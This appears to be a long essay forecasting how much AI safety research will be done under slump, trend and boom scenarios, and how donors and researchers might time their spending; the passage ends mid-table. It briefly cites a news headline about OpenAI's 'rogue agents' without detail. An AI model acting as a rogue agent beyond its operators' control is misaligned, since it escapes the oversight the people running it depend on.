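### Adding up the years

If yearly effort grows at a steady rate, the total up to the deadline is:

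**cumulative effort = N × ((1 + g)^T − 1) ÷ ln(1 + g)**

N is yearly effort at the start, in FTEs. g is the yearly growth rate as a fraction, so 21% is 0.21. T is the number of years until the deadline, ln is the natural logarithm, and the result is in researcher-years.

The formula adds up N × (1 + g)^t over every moment t from now until T, so it includes people who join partway through a year. If the headcount starts at 620 and grows by 21% a year, adding the headcounts at the start of each of the first three years (620, 750 and 908) gives about 2,280, while the formula gives about 2,500. If g is zero, the formula divides zero by zero, and the total is N × T.

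The table starts from McAleese's first count of 620 technical FTEs. His corrected count of 604 would lower each result by less than 3%.

| Yearly growth | Years to the deadline | Researcher-years |
|---|---|---|
| 21% | 3 | about 2,500 |
| 21% | 10 | about 18,600 |
| 60% | 3 | about 4,100 |

These totals cover only dedicated safety organisations. They leave out AI systems and the university researchers who write most of the safety papers at large conferences.

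At 21% growth, ten years give about 7.4 times as much total work as three years. This ratio matters when choosing between projects for early and late deadlines. Extending the deadline from three years to four adds about 1,200 researcher-years at 21% growth, while keeping the three-year deadline and raising growth to 60% adds about 1,600.

A forecaster who is unsure of the deadline should calculate the total for each possible date and average the totals. If the deadline is equally likely to be three or ten years away, the average of the two totals is about 10,600 researcher-years. Using the average deadline of 6.5 years instead gives only about 8,000, because later years add more work than earlier ones.

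### Setting the deadline and the starting value

The deadline for useful safety work depends partly on what AI companies do. Fifteen forecasters on Metaculus, a website that collects and scores predictions, expected general AI in May 2030 if three AI companies restrained their capabilities work before 2026, and in April 2028 if they did not, which is what happened. Fifteen is a small sample, and the deadline could fall before or after general AI arrives, so it is safer to try several dates.

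The scenarios start from the number of research, engineering and policy staff at dedicated organisations. The combined headcount of about 1,370 mixes figures from September 2025 and March 2026. At 21% growth, it would reach about 1,700 by January 2027. A forecast that also includes academics would need a higher starting value.

### Three scenarios

The table covers the three years from January 2027. The growth rates for the slump and the boom and all the numbers for AI systems are judgements.

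| | Slump | Trend | Boom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | AI shares fall, donors make few new grants, companies return staff to products | Staff numbers grow as they have in the past | New donors give quickly, and incidents keep companies and governments worried |
| Yearly growth in staff | −20% to 0% | 21% to 30% | 40% to 60% |
| Staff in January 2030 | 870–1,700 | 3,000–3,700 | 4,700–7,000 |
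| Human work (researcher-years) | 3,700–5,100 | 6,900–7,800 | 8,800–11,200 |
| Work by AI systems (human equivalent) | 350 | 1,300 | 6,200 |
| Total | 4,100–5,500 | 8,200–9,100 | 15,000–17,400 |

In the trend scenario, AI systems do the work of 100 people in 2027, and that amount triples each year. In the boom, it starts at 200 and grows fivefold each year, and in the slump it starts at 50 and doubles each year. The true amount could also be close to zero if agents need heavy supervision. The boom produces nearly twice as much work as the trend with AI systems included, but only about 40% more without them.

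There is already good evidence that funding is booming. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the foundation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI progress, is roughly tripling its capacity.

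The number of staff will probably grow more slowly than funding. Coefficient encourages grantees to budget for more computing power and higher salaries, which raises the cost of each researcher. It also reports that there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and names its own staff time as the main limit on its growth.

Reaching the top of the boom range would require exceptional recruitment. Growth of 60% in the first year means hiring 1,020 more people, plus 170 replacements if a tenth of the staff leave. The two large fellowships might supply about 360 of these 1,190 hires. Employers would have to recruit the other 830 directly, mostly from industry and universities. That seems possible for one year but much harder to sustain for three.

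Grants that cover several years would make a slump more gradual. Coefficient's grantmakers recommended more than $70 million for Redwood Research over two years and $68 million for Epoch over three. If all of Coefficient's grantees spent their money evenly over three years, starting in the year of the grant, they would spend about $510 million in 2026, counting only commitments since 2024. If Coefficient then made no new grants, they would still have about $450 million for 2027 and $330 million for 2028, but nothing for 2029. The slump scenario therefore assumes a decline of up to 20% a year rather than an immediate collapse.

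The money that donors have already committed makes the boom somewhat more likely than the trend. A reasonable first guess is 45% for the boom, 35% for the trend and 20% for the slump. Weighting the middle of each range by these probabilities gives about 8,000 researcher-years of human work. A planner should still look at all three scenarios, because a training programme sized for the boom could produce far too many graduates in the slump.

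### Why the drivers move together

Forecasters often estimate each donor or driver separately and add the medians. Dillon (2021) explains in *An analysis of Metaculus predictions of future EA resources* that the result can differ from the median of the total, because forecasts of giving usually include a small chance of a very large sum.

For example, suppose ten donors each have a 20% chance of giving $100 million and otherwise give nothing. Each donor's median gift is zero, so the medians add up to zero. If the donors decide independently, however, the median total is $200 million. If they all own the same AI shares, and all give when the price is high and none when it is low, the median total is zero, with a 20% chance of $1 billion. The average total is $200 million in both cases.

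The new AI donors are closer to the second case. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe put the charitable assets of the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees at about $370 billion. Giving away 10% of that each year would provide $37 billion for all causes. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports her estimate that the annual figure could approach $100 billion if valuations doubled and donors gave a larger share. Halving the valuations would cut the $37 billion to about $18 billion. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) that it had "basically no idea" how large it might become.

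Such estimates can change quickly, as they did in the weeks before Anthropic's share sale. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that prospective buyers valued the company at up to $2 trillion in early October, and at $1.4–1.5 trillion after a briefing on its finances. On 5 November, the Nasdaq 100 index of large, mostly technology companies fell by 6.4%, and investors began discussing valuations of $1.2–1.3 trillion, but the final price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion.

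A crash would also press AI companies to cut their budgets, though not all equally. Anthropic has just raised more than $100 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), so it could pay for safety research through a long slump if it chose to. OpenAI has not yet listed its shares and could find it harder to raise money after a crash.

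TNW argues that a fall in AI shares would shrink the budget for outside scrutiny just as the case for scrutiny grew stronger. Its point about the budget is convincing, but it is less certain that the case for scrutiny would grow stronger. If investors stopped paying for new data centres, AI progress might slow and the deadline might come later. AI companies might also lay off engineers whom safety organisations could hire.

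Fast AI progress, by contrast, increases funding and alarm but shortens the time available. The next table gives human work in researcher-years for the same three growth ranges and three possible deadlines.

| Growth in staff | January 2029 | January 2030 | January 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slump | 2,700–3,400 | 3,700–5,100 | 5,100–8,500 |
| Trend | 4,100–4,500 | 6,900–7,800 | 14,200–17,600 |
| Boom | 4,900–5,600 | 8,800–11,200 | 22,100–34,300 |

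If a boom comes with a deadline in 2029, people do less safety work in total than they would with trend growth and a deadline in 2030, and possibly less than in a slump that delays the deadline until 2032. Adding the work of AI systems leaves the gap between the boom and the trend about the same. The boom produces 6,100–6,800 researcher-years over two years, compared with 8,200–9,100 over three years of trend growth.

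A forecaster should therefore choose the deadline and the growth rate together. The largest numbers in the table depend on both rapid growth and a late deadline. The largest of all would also require nearly 18,000 staff by 2032, so it is probably too high in any case.

### Common errors and their direction

Counting commitments as spending makes the total too high in a boom and too low in a slump. Under the three-year assumption, Coefficient's $1 billion of commitments in 2026 would correspond to only $510 million of spending. If it made no grants in 2027, the count would be zero, but grantees would still spend $450 million.

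Coefficient's totals for 2026, for example, are hard to reconcile. TNW reports that Coefficient was on track to give away $2 billion, about half of it to global health charities. Yet it expected to commit more than $1 billion to technical AI safety and related work, and had already committed over $150 million to biosecurity. These sums exceed $2 billion even without farm animals, another of its large causes. One total may include money for later years that the other leaves out, or Coefficient may have expanded its plans after Berger gave his figure.

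Counting a grant twice inflates the total. According to the *2025 Letter from the CEO*, Coefficient Giving directed more than $200 million across all causes in 2025 from donors other than Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. Those donors may also report the same gifts.

The same thing can happen with people. Berger told Smith that the British and American government institutes have had trouble keeping staff. If some of those who leave move to non-profits, adding up every organisation's hiring plans will overstate growth.

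Mixing definitions can overstate or understate growth. A forecaster who compares the narrow count of 48 conference papers for 2022 with the broad count of 2,000 for 2025 will conclude that safety papers multiplied by about 40. Comparing the broad count of 600 for 2022 with the narrow count of 744 for 2025 gives growth of only 24% in three years.

When researchers relabel existing work as AI safety, the field appears to grow faster than it does. *Long list of AI questions*, a collection of proposed forecasting questions, suggests counting academics who list "AI safety/alignment" or a similar term on their CVs. That count would be useful, but relabelling would inflate it.

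A planner who treats the amount of work as a measure of progress may be too optimistic, even if the forecast total is correct. Metaculus forecasters have separately estimated what share of alignment experts will consider the available techniques sufficient in 2029. In September 2025 the median forecast was 41%, and the middle half of the forecast distribution ran from 22% to 55%. The amount of work could triple by 2029 and most experts could still consider the techniques insufficient, if the problem turns out to be hard or much of the work is poor.

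### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasters have predicted paper counts over short periods fairly well. Metaculus' question *How many e-prints on AI Safety, Interpretability or Explainability will be published* covered papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before journals publish them. For the six months from December 2020, the forecast was 287 papers and the result was 260. For the two years from February 2021, the median forecast on Metaculus was 1,464 and the result was 1,211. Both forecasts were somewhat too high.

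One-year forecasts of grants were also reasonably accurate. Metaculus' *How much will Open Philanthropy grant in their focus area* (2021) gave a median forecast of $50.3 million for that year's grants on risks from advanced AI, and Open Philanthropy gave $64.1 million.

Longer-range forecasts of grants did badly. When predictions for 2025 closed in May of that year, the median was $75.5 million and the upper quartile was $119 million, according to Metaculus' *How much money will Open Philanthropy grant towards AI risk reduction* (2021). Coefficient later reported $351 million for its technical AI safety portfolio in 2025. The question may define AI risk differently, but that is unlikely to explain most of the gap. When Dillon summarised the forecasts in 2021, the 90th percentile for 2025 was only $220 million.

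The Metaculus forecasts for 2030 are already out of date. In November 2025 the median was $157 million and the upper quartile was $473 million, but Coefficient expected to commit more than twice the upper quartile in 2026. Only 20 people had made predictions, and some may not have returned to update them. Paper counts may be easier to predict than funding because they depend on thousands of researchers, while one foundation can triple its grants when its leaders change their minds.

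Another paper count, which is about to close, is Metaculus' *How many e-prints on AI Safety, Interpretability or Explainability will be published*. In February 2025 its median forecast for 2021 through 2026 was 7,060 papers, with an interquartile range of 4,700 to 10,150. If researchers were posting 520 papers a year at the start, twice the earlier six-month result, the cumulative formula gives annual growth of about 27% for the median and about 14% and 40% for the quartiles.

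The same formula shows that two median forecasts conflict. At 27% growth, researchers would be posting about 2,200 papers a year by the end of 2026. But the Metaculus median for the ten years to February 2031 was 14,400 papers, which leaves about 1,800 a year for the remaining four years. Different people made the two forecasts, and both medians can be right only if output falls.

Questions about companies are harder to interpret. In September 2025 forecasters gave a 64% chance that some leading AI company would have no internal safety team in 2026, and the question resolved yes. This may be weak evidence of a retreat from safety work, because "leading" could include companies far behind OpenAI and Anthropic. *Long list of AI questions*, which proposed almost the same question, counts any company that has recently trained a model with at least a hundredth of the computing power of the largest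 training run. According to Metaculus' *Will every frontier AI lab collaborate with at least one other*, by June 2026 forecasters gave a 28% chance that some leading company would have no safety team in 2030, and only an 11% chance that every frontier company would be working with another on safety research at the start of that year.

### What would change the forecast

Forecasters should choose the signs of a boom or a slump in advance, because otherwise they may explain away whatever happens. The thresholds for papers in the first row are the quartiles above, and the other thresholds are judgements.

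| When to check | What to check | Sign of a boom | Sign of a slump |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | arXiv papers from 2021 through 2026 | More than 10,150 | Fewer than 4,700 |
| Spring 2027 | Anthropic's share price, when many employees can first sell or donate most of their shares | Above $166, double the IPO price | Below $42, half the IPO price |
| July 2027 | Safety's share of Anthropic's computing power for AI research, 6% in July 2026 | Above 10% | Below 3% |
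| December 2027 | Safety's share of papers at the three large conferences, 8.3% in 2026 | Above 11% | Below 8% |
| January 2028 | Staff at dedicated organisations, from about 1,700 a year earlier | More than 2,400 | Fewer than 1,700 |
| Early 2028 | Coefficient's new commitments to technical AI safety during 2027 | Above $1.5 billion | Below $500 million |

The staff count is the most direct check, but only if someone repeats it with the same search rules. The July check depends on Anthropic publishing its figure again.

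Outside ratings can help a forecaster when companies publish little. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) lowered the overall grades of OpenAI, xAI, DeepSeek and Z.ai from their winter levels and raised only Meta's. Anthropic had the highest grade, a C+. The grades measure conduct rather than effort, so a company's grade could fall while it hires more safety staff. Falling grades at several leading companies would still be a reason to look for cuts to safety work.

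A forecaster can also decide in advance how much each sign should change her probabilities. Suppose she starts with a 45% chance of a boom, 35% that the trend continues and 20% of a slump. She thinks Coefficient has a 60% chance of committing more than $1.5 billion in 2027 if there is a boom, 20% if the trend continues and 5% in a slump. If it does commit that much, she multiplies each starting probability by the matching chance, which gives 27%, 7% and 1%. She then divides each result by their sum, 35%, which raises the boom to 77% and lowers the trend to 20% and the slump to 3%.

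She should not then repeat the full calculation for a high Anthropic share price. Some of Coefficient's money comes from Anthropic stock, so the two signs partly reflect the same event.

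## Using the forecast to decide what to do and when

Extra work or money does more good where others supply little of it. A forecast of how much safety work will be done therefore helps a planner decide how much one more piece of work is worth, which deadline to prepare for, and when to spend.

### What one more researcher-year is worth

Nobody knows how much work it will take to make very capable AI systems safe. Suppose the answer lies between 1,000 and 1 million researcher-years, and is as likely to fall between 1,000 and 2,000 as between 100,000 and 200,000. That range contains about ten doublings, so each doubling of total work raises the chance of success by about 10 percentage points. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argues that problems of very uncertain difficulty behave roughly like this. As a formula:

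**P = a + b × ln x**

P is the chance of success, x is all the work done by the deadline, and a and b are constants. In the example, b is about 0.145. The value of one more unit of work is the slope of the curve:

**dP/dx = b ÷ x**

An extra 100 researcher-years add about 0.3 percentage points to the chance of success if the field will do 5,000 in total, and half as much if it will do 10,000. The constant b is the same in both cases, so a planner who only wants to compare them can ignore it and use 1/x.

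At the midpoint of each range in the previous section, total work is about 4,800 researcher-years in the slump, 8,650 in the trend and 16,200 in the boom. An extra researcher-year is therefore worth about 3.4 times as much in the slump as in the boom. These totals leave out work done before 2027, which also belongs in x, and including it would narrow the gap.

A planner who doesn't know which scenario will happen should estimate the value of extra work by averaging 1/x across the scenarios, where x is the total number of researcher-years. With a 20% chance of a slump, a 35% chance that the trend continues and a 45% chance of a boom, the average total is about 11,300 researcher-years, but dividing 1 by that average understates the value of extra work by about a fifth. The slump accounts for 38% of the expected value of an extra researcher-year, while the boom accounts for 25% despite being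 more than twice as likely. Work that would still be useful in a slump therefore deserves more attention than the slump's probability suggests.

### Preparing for an early deadline or a late one

Some safety work is useful only if very capable AI comes soon, such as building monitoring software for the agents that companies use now. Other work takes years to pay off, such as funding doctorates. Cotton-Barratt compared the two in 2015. He defined "soon" as within 20 years and "later" as the 50 years after that, and wrote S and L for the safety problem in each case. His first model assumes that present work has no effect on how much work others do:

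**v(S) ÷ v(L) = [p(S) ÷ p(L)] × [n(S) ÷ n(L)] × [r(L) ÷ r(S)]**

Here v is the value of one more unit of work, p the probability of facing the problem, and n the relevance of work done now. The total work on the problem by its deadline, r, is inverted because marginal value is proportional to 1/r. Cotton-Barratt collected guesses from colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford. The last row of the table comes from his second model.

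| Ratio | Guesses | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, soon ÷ later | Eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance of present work, soon ÷ later | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| Total work by the deadline, later ÷ soon | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| Work already done, later ÷ soon | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

Multiplying the medians gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3. An extra unit of work on the early problem was worth about three times as much, even though his colleagues thought AI was much less likely to come soon, because so few people would have time to work on it.

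The second model assumes that present work makes the field grow. If someone adds 1% to all the work done so far, the total stays 1% higher in every later year. With logarithmic returns, that 1% adds the same amount to the chance of success whenever the deadline comes, so the future total doesn't matter. The value of one unit of work depends on the percentage it adds, and therefore on how much work people have already done. The result is 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on the later problem is worth about one and a half times as much.

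Cotton-Barratt chose the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them. The guesses also vary enough to overturn either result. The first model gives 0.12 with the lowest guess in each row and 153 with the highest.

A figure from the previous section can replace the guess of 10. At 21% yearly growth, technical staff would do 7.4 times as much work in the next ten years as in the next three. Using 7.4 in the first model lowers its result from 3.3 to 2.4, which still favours the early problem. The second model still gives 0.66 because it does not use the future total.

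However, the ratio of 7.4 leaves out past work, which Cotton-Barratt's r includes. If the field had always grown by 21% a year, the ratio with past work included would be 3.8, and the first model would give only about 1.3. Much early research is no longer relevant, so the best ratio is probably between 3.8 and 7.4.

The 0.22 also needs replacing, because it compares the 20 years after 2015 with the 50 years after that. A planner who thinks a three-year deadline is as likely as a ten-year one would use 1 instead. In the first model, work for the early deadline is then worth between 6 and 11 times as much as work for the later one. In the second, the later problem is now the better choice only if more work has already gone into the early one. The change in probabilities matters more than the change from 10 to 7.4.

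Cotton-Barratt also suspected that people avoid preparing for early AI because they would look foolish if it did not come. That bias may have since reversed. In 2026 one reader of Toby Ord's essay for the Global Priorities Project thought that people who expect AI soon had more influence on the discussion than their view deserved.

### When logarithmic returns fail

Cotton-Barratt warns that his results depend heavily on assuming logarithmic returns. If the chance of success instead rises with the square root of total work, returns diminish more slowly and marginal value is proportional to 1/√x. The first model then gives 0.22 × 1.5 × √7.4 = 0.9, which slightly favours the later problem, even though the guesses about AI are unchanged.

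*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* models a philanthropist who must fund a threshold amount of safety research before advanced AI arrives. In the model, everything goes well if the research reaches the threshold, and humanity dies out if it doesn't. Spending early protects against AI arriving early, but investing the money first pays for more research in total.

If nobody has any idea where the threshold lies, the logarithm may still be a fair approximation. But if researchers knew that the problem needed between 8,000 and 12,000 researcher-years, one more researcher-year would help only in the trend scenario. In the slump the total would fall far short, and in the boom the field would already have done enough. A planner who followed the 1/x rule would concentrate on the slump, where her work would make no difference.

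The logarithm also doesn't account for the order in which work must be done. Suppose a safety method needs four experiments of nine months each, and researchers have to see the results of one before they can design the next. The experiments take three years in total, so they have to start by January 2027 to meet a January 2030 deadline. Adding a thousand researchers in 2029 would greatly increase the total amount of work but could not make up for a late start.

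### Ord's reasons for working earlier or later

Toby Ord's essay gives one main reason to wait, which he calls nearsightedness. People see distant problems less clearly than near ones, so a researcher who starts early may choose the wrong risk, the wrong part of the right risk, or a technical approach when a law would have worked better.

Against this he sets four reasons to act early:

- **Course setting.** If a field is heading in the wrong direction, the correction saves more work the sooner it comes.
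- **Self-improvement.** A skill learned at the start of a career is useful for longer, and so is a better-run organisation. Ord includes making an organisation less likely to collapse.
- **Growth.** Money can earn a return, and people can recruit others. Recruitment can grow by more than 10% a year until the most easily interested people have joined, and then it slows.
- **Serial depth.** Some research has to proceed in stages, like the experiments above. Ord was least sure of this reason, and the business examples he knew of suggested starting only a couple of years ahead.

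He concluded that people should do more planning, training and recruitment at first and more specialised research later. Money, influence and general skills are good to build early because people can use them on whatever problem turns out to matter. He allowed for some early research, since it can show whether a risk is real, persuade academics to take it seriously and help attract donors.

With a deadline in three to ten years instead of the decades Ord assumed, nearsightedness is a weaker reason to wait, because researchers can already experiment on systems that may resemble the dangerous ones. Growth is also a weaker reason to invest. Money that earns 5% a year is worth only 16% more after three years, and a student who starts a five-year doctorate in 2027 will finish after an early deadline. Serial depth matters more, since a project that needs three years may have no room for delay.

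He also warned that rapid recruitment could change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse. That warning applies to a boom in which the field has to fill more than a thousand jobs in a year.

### How fast a donor should spend

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models several of these considerations for one funder who controls all the philanthropic money for AI safety. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI about as capable as people across most tasks. Each year the funder divides the money between safety research, influence over AI developers, and savings that earn a return.

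Research and influence build up over time but also lose value, as methods go out of date and influential contacts lose their importance. Together they determine how prepared the world is. The chance of success follows an S-shaped curve:

**Q = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−l × (S − S₀)))**

S is preparedness, S₀ is the level that gives a 50% chance of success, and l sets how steep the curve is. For each year, the model multiplies Q by the probability that AGI arrives that year. It adds up the results, giving later years slightly less weight because another catastrophe might come first, and searches for the spending plan with the highest total.

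Cook and Corlouer assumed that doubling a year's research spending speeds up progress by only 23%. Under that assumption, spending $100 million in each of two years produces much more research than spending $200 million in one. This is a reason for a funder not to spend everything at once, even if AGI seems close.

The table shows the average share of its money that the funder should have spent each year from 2022 to 2030. Cook and Corlouer's text gives more than one figure for two of the cases.

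| Median date of AGI | Safety is easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 6–8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5–9% |

They estimated that donors were then spending at most 3% a year. If safety is hard, the S-curve implies that a little preparation achieves almost nothing. A funder then does better to save until it can afford enough to reach the steep part of the curve, unless AGI is too close to leave time for that.

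Cook later ran the model with uncertain inputs, and the results supported the advice to spend faster more strongly than they supported the highest percentages. The best constant rate was 4% to 6% a year. If the funder could change the rate once, in 2030, the best plan was to spend about 8% a year until then and 6% afterwards.

The inputs are now badly out of date. The model started with $4 billion for AI safety, out of an estimated $32.3 billion held by donors in effective altruism. Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune made up more than half of that larger sum, and FTX went bankrupt less than three weeks after Cook and Corlouer published. Since then, Anthropic's donors have pledged far more than the $4 billion. A median of 2030, which was eight years away in 2022, is now less than four years away.

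Even with new inputs, the model would have serious weaknesses. Cook and Corlouer think the worst is that it leaves out research funded by others, such as academic work. It has about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook reports thinking about some of his choices for only five minutes. It also assumes that returns to spending stay the same over time and that spending cannot delay AGI. Real funders have to guess what the others will do, so they may give the field too little money early on because each is waiting for another to pay, or all rush in and compete for the same few researchers.

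The middle estimate for Anthropic's donors assumed that recipients spend the money evenly over ten years, or 10% of the original sum a year. This is close to the model's recommended rate for a median of 2040 or 2050 and much slower than its recommended rate for 2030. A donor who expects a deadline around 2030 should plan to spend faster than 10% a year.

### Giving before Anthropic's donors arrive

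In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, Jeff Kaufman gives small donors similar advice, using a simpler argument. In his example, $100,000 would raise a charity's income by 9% this year but by only 1% next year, after much richer donors arrive. If returns are logarithmic, the early gift is worth almost nine times as much.

Kaufman told a commenter that his argument was more about smooth funding than diminishing returns. A charity can probably use the money better if it grows from $1.2 million to $10 million than if it grows from $1.1 million to $10.1 million. He knew from running a project that expansion takes time. He also regretted not giving more to 80,000 Hours, the careers charity, before Open Philanthropy began to fund it.

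Several readers of *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* doubted that the money would come. Michael Dickens guessed a 50% chance that Anthropic would never go public and only a 30% chance that it would do so by the end of 2028, but it went public in November 2026. Nick Laing's objection still stands. He expected many of the newly rich to find reasons to keep money they had meant to give away, and noted that few people under 40 have given away millions after a windfall.

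Vasco Grilo argued that large funders could predict the new money as well as Kaufman could, so they should already have moved their own spending forward until a dollar did as much good in one year as in the next. Small donors would then gain nothing by giving early. Coefficient expected to commit about three times as much to technical AI safety in 2026 as in 2025. This increase could mean that it had not moved enough spending forward, but it may also have found more good projects in 2026, so the increase does not show that a dollar given earlier did more good.

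For the field as a whole, Kaufman's tenfold increase is too large. Philanthropic funding could rise from about $1.6 billion in 2026 to $2–7 billion in 2028. By his reasoning, a dollar given now is worth 1.25 to 4.4 times as much as one given in 2028. Giving now could have a larger advantage for a small charity that Anthropic's donors are likely to discover, and may have no advantage for a charity they will ignore.

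Donors can still give early. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and Kumar Garg, president of Renaissance Philanthropy, told the Associated Press that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". Kaufman followed his own advice, reporting in *Donating 80% While It Still Counts* that he and his wife had given away half their income since 2014 but drew on savings to give 81% in 2025. He gave more partly because of the coming money, but mainly because of the speed of AI progress.

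### The case for waiting

Large donors have an argument for saving their money instead. In Forethought's July 2026 podcast *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, the researchers Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson discuss keeping most philanthropic money until AI systems are rapidly improving AI. They think investments in AI could plausibly grow by a factor of 10 to 100 by then. The money could also buy research from AI systems, so a shortage of people to hire would no longer matter.

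Manifund, a platform for charitable funding, replied in August with *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*. It said MacAskill's draft suggested that a large donor might give 5% of its philanthropic budget before the end of 2029, and thought 30% to 50% would be better. Its main argument is that other donors hold AI shares too. Someone who gives $1 billion now might supply half of all the relevant philanthropy. If she waits until the money grows to $10 billion, other people's AI fortunes will also have grown tenfold, and in Manifund's example she would supply 1% of $1 trillion a year.

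The safety forecast supports this argument if AI shares grow only moderately. A gift of $1 million is about 0.06% of this year's safety philanthropy. If the donor waits until 2028, and by then her shares have doubled and total giving has reached $7 billion, her $2 million would be only 0.03%. Waiting would be better if her investments grew much faster than other donors' fortunes, but most of those donors own the same kind of shares.

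Manifund adds that new organisations need time to find out what works and earn trust, and that donors need practice. MacAskill partly agrees. According to Forethought, he worries that good philanthropy may depend on learning from the real world in stages, which no amount of AI labour could speed up. Forethought also says the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors.

Some of the disagreement is about values. One reader of *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* explained that MacAskill thinks some futures in which humanity survives are far better than others, so he cares relatively more about steering towards the best ones. There may still be time for that once very powerful AI exists. But a donor whose main aim is to prevent AI from causing a catastrophe has a deadline, after which any money she still holds can no longer serve that aim.

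### How new money displaces other money

All these comparisons assume that other people stick to their plans. Crowding out occurs when they respond to new money or work by supplying less. If others cut back by a fraction k of what a donor adds, the total grows by only 1 − k for each unit the donor adds.

Suppose a donor gives $100,000 to a charity, and the charity's main funder then reduces its grant by $60,000. The charity gains only $40,000. If the funder spends the $60,000 on another safety project that does half as much good per dollar, the gift does as much good as an extra $70,000 for the charity. If the funder moves the money to global health, safety work gains only $40,000. The donor should therefore ask what the main funder would do with any money it withdraws from the charity.

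Crowding out is likely if a funder fills whatever gap is left in a charity's budget. It is less likely if the funder has decided on a fixed amount or would never support the charity. An early gift can also attract more funding, if it helps a new group produce results that persuade a large funder to support it.

Jobs work in a similar way. A researcher who takes a post that already has funding adds only the difference between her work and what would have been done in the post without her. Most of her work is a net gain in a boom, when the post might otherwise have stayed empty, but little of it may be in a slump, when an equally good researcher might have taken the job.

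### Finding work that others will leave undone

The conference papers are a first clue to which subjects others neglect. They include 657 on interpretability but only 34 on scheming and deception. If paper counts measured the amount of work done, the two subjects were equally important, and the value of work on each grew with the logarithm of its amount, one more paper on scheming and deception would add about 19 times as much value as one more on interpretability.

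Those conditions probably don't hold, partly because much work on policy and control never reaches a conference. Control has only nine papers, so a planner who saw only the papers would think almost nobody was working on it. But Coefficient's grantmakers have recommended more than $70 million for Redwood Research alone.

There may also be little work on a subject because researchers have tried it and found no good way to make progress, or because it requires access to models that only AI companies have. Researchers who study scheming, for example, may need a model that schemes or a convincing imitation of one. As more capable models appear, a subject that was impossible to study last year may attract many researchers next year.

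A planner could start with the rare subjects and search for each one in preprints, company websites and lists of recent grants. She could then ask a few researchers in the subject what they would have another colleague do, and why nobody has done it already. It is a better sign if they can't find anyone to do the work than if they tried it for a year and made no progress.

She should also ask which donors will be able to pay for the work. A reader of Kaufman's post noted that much Anthropic equity is pledged to American public charities, which the law bars from supporting candidates. Organisations such as METR refuse money from AI companies and their executives. Another reader expected the new donors to concentrate on the United States. Money from other sources may therefore be more useful in politics, independent testing and countries where few of the new donors live.

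*we need unhobbled donors* recommends that today's donors concentrate on starting new projects, because the largest funders are reasonably good at giving projects their second and third large grants. This advice makes sense if the forecast is a boom. In a slump, those later grants may never come, and a donor who has started ten new groups may see most of them close.

### A funder's decision

Suppose a foundation has $30 million for AI safety and can spend it in any year from 2027 to 2029. In the slump, other philanthropists spend $1.2 billion on safety in 2027, $0.9 billion in 2028 and $0.6 billion in 2029. In the boom, they spend $2.5 billion, $5 billion and $7 billion. These amounts are invented, though the boom roughly follows the upper estimates for donors.

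The table uses Kaufman's measure, the percentage by which a gift raises funding in the year it is given. For the plan that spreads the money over three years, the figure is the sum of the three yearly percentages. In the last row, AI shares halve in the slump and double in the boom.

| Plan | Slump | Boom |
|---|---|---|
| Give $30 million in 2027 | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| Give $10 million each year | 3.6% | 0.7% |
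| Hold cash and give it all in 2029 | 5.0% | 0.4% |
| Hold AI shares and give it all in 2029 | 2.5% | 0.9% |

If the foundation were sure of a boom, it should give everything in 2027, before the new donors arrive. If it were sure of a slump, it should keep cash until 2029, when good organisations would be short of money. AI shares are a poor way to prepare for a slump, because they lose value just when the foundation needs them. Holding them does no better than giving in 2027 if there is a slump, and worse if there is a boom.

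If we consider only the slump and the boom, holding cash until 2029 beats giving everything in 2027 when the chance of a slump is above 24%. The first guess was 20% for a slump and 45% for a boom, so the slump's chance is 31% if we leave out the trend scenario. Waiting wins narrowly, but a deadline before 2029 would make the held money worthless. Fast AI progress may bring both the boom and an early deadline, so the foundation should not hold back everything.

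A sensible compromise would be to give $20 million in 2027 and keep $10 million in cash. The early money should go to things that take time, such as new organisations, experienced mentors and research that must proceed in stages. In early 2028 the foundation can check how much Coefficient committed during 2027. If new commitments were below $500 million, it would keep the reserve to rescue good teams in 2029. If they were above $1.5 billion, it would spend the reserve at once on work that the new donors are unlikely to support.

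The foundation should ask each grantee who else would have funded its work. In the boom, a popular interpretability group might have raised $1 million elsewhere, so giving it that much could do less good than giving $300,000 to an independent testing group that refuses company donations.

### A researcher's decision

An experienced safety researcher is deciding whether to do her own research from January 2027 onward, or to spend 2027 training two newcomers and then return to research. In 2028, each newcomer who finds a safety job does half as much work as she does, and in 2029 the same amount. Suppose the chance that a newcomer gets such a job, and would not have got one without her, is 25% in the slump and 80% in the boom. The table gives the expected work in researcher-years.

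| Deadline | Plan | Slump | Boom |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2029 | Research throughout | 2 | 2 |
| January 2029 | Train first | 1.25 | 1.8 |
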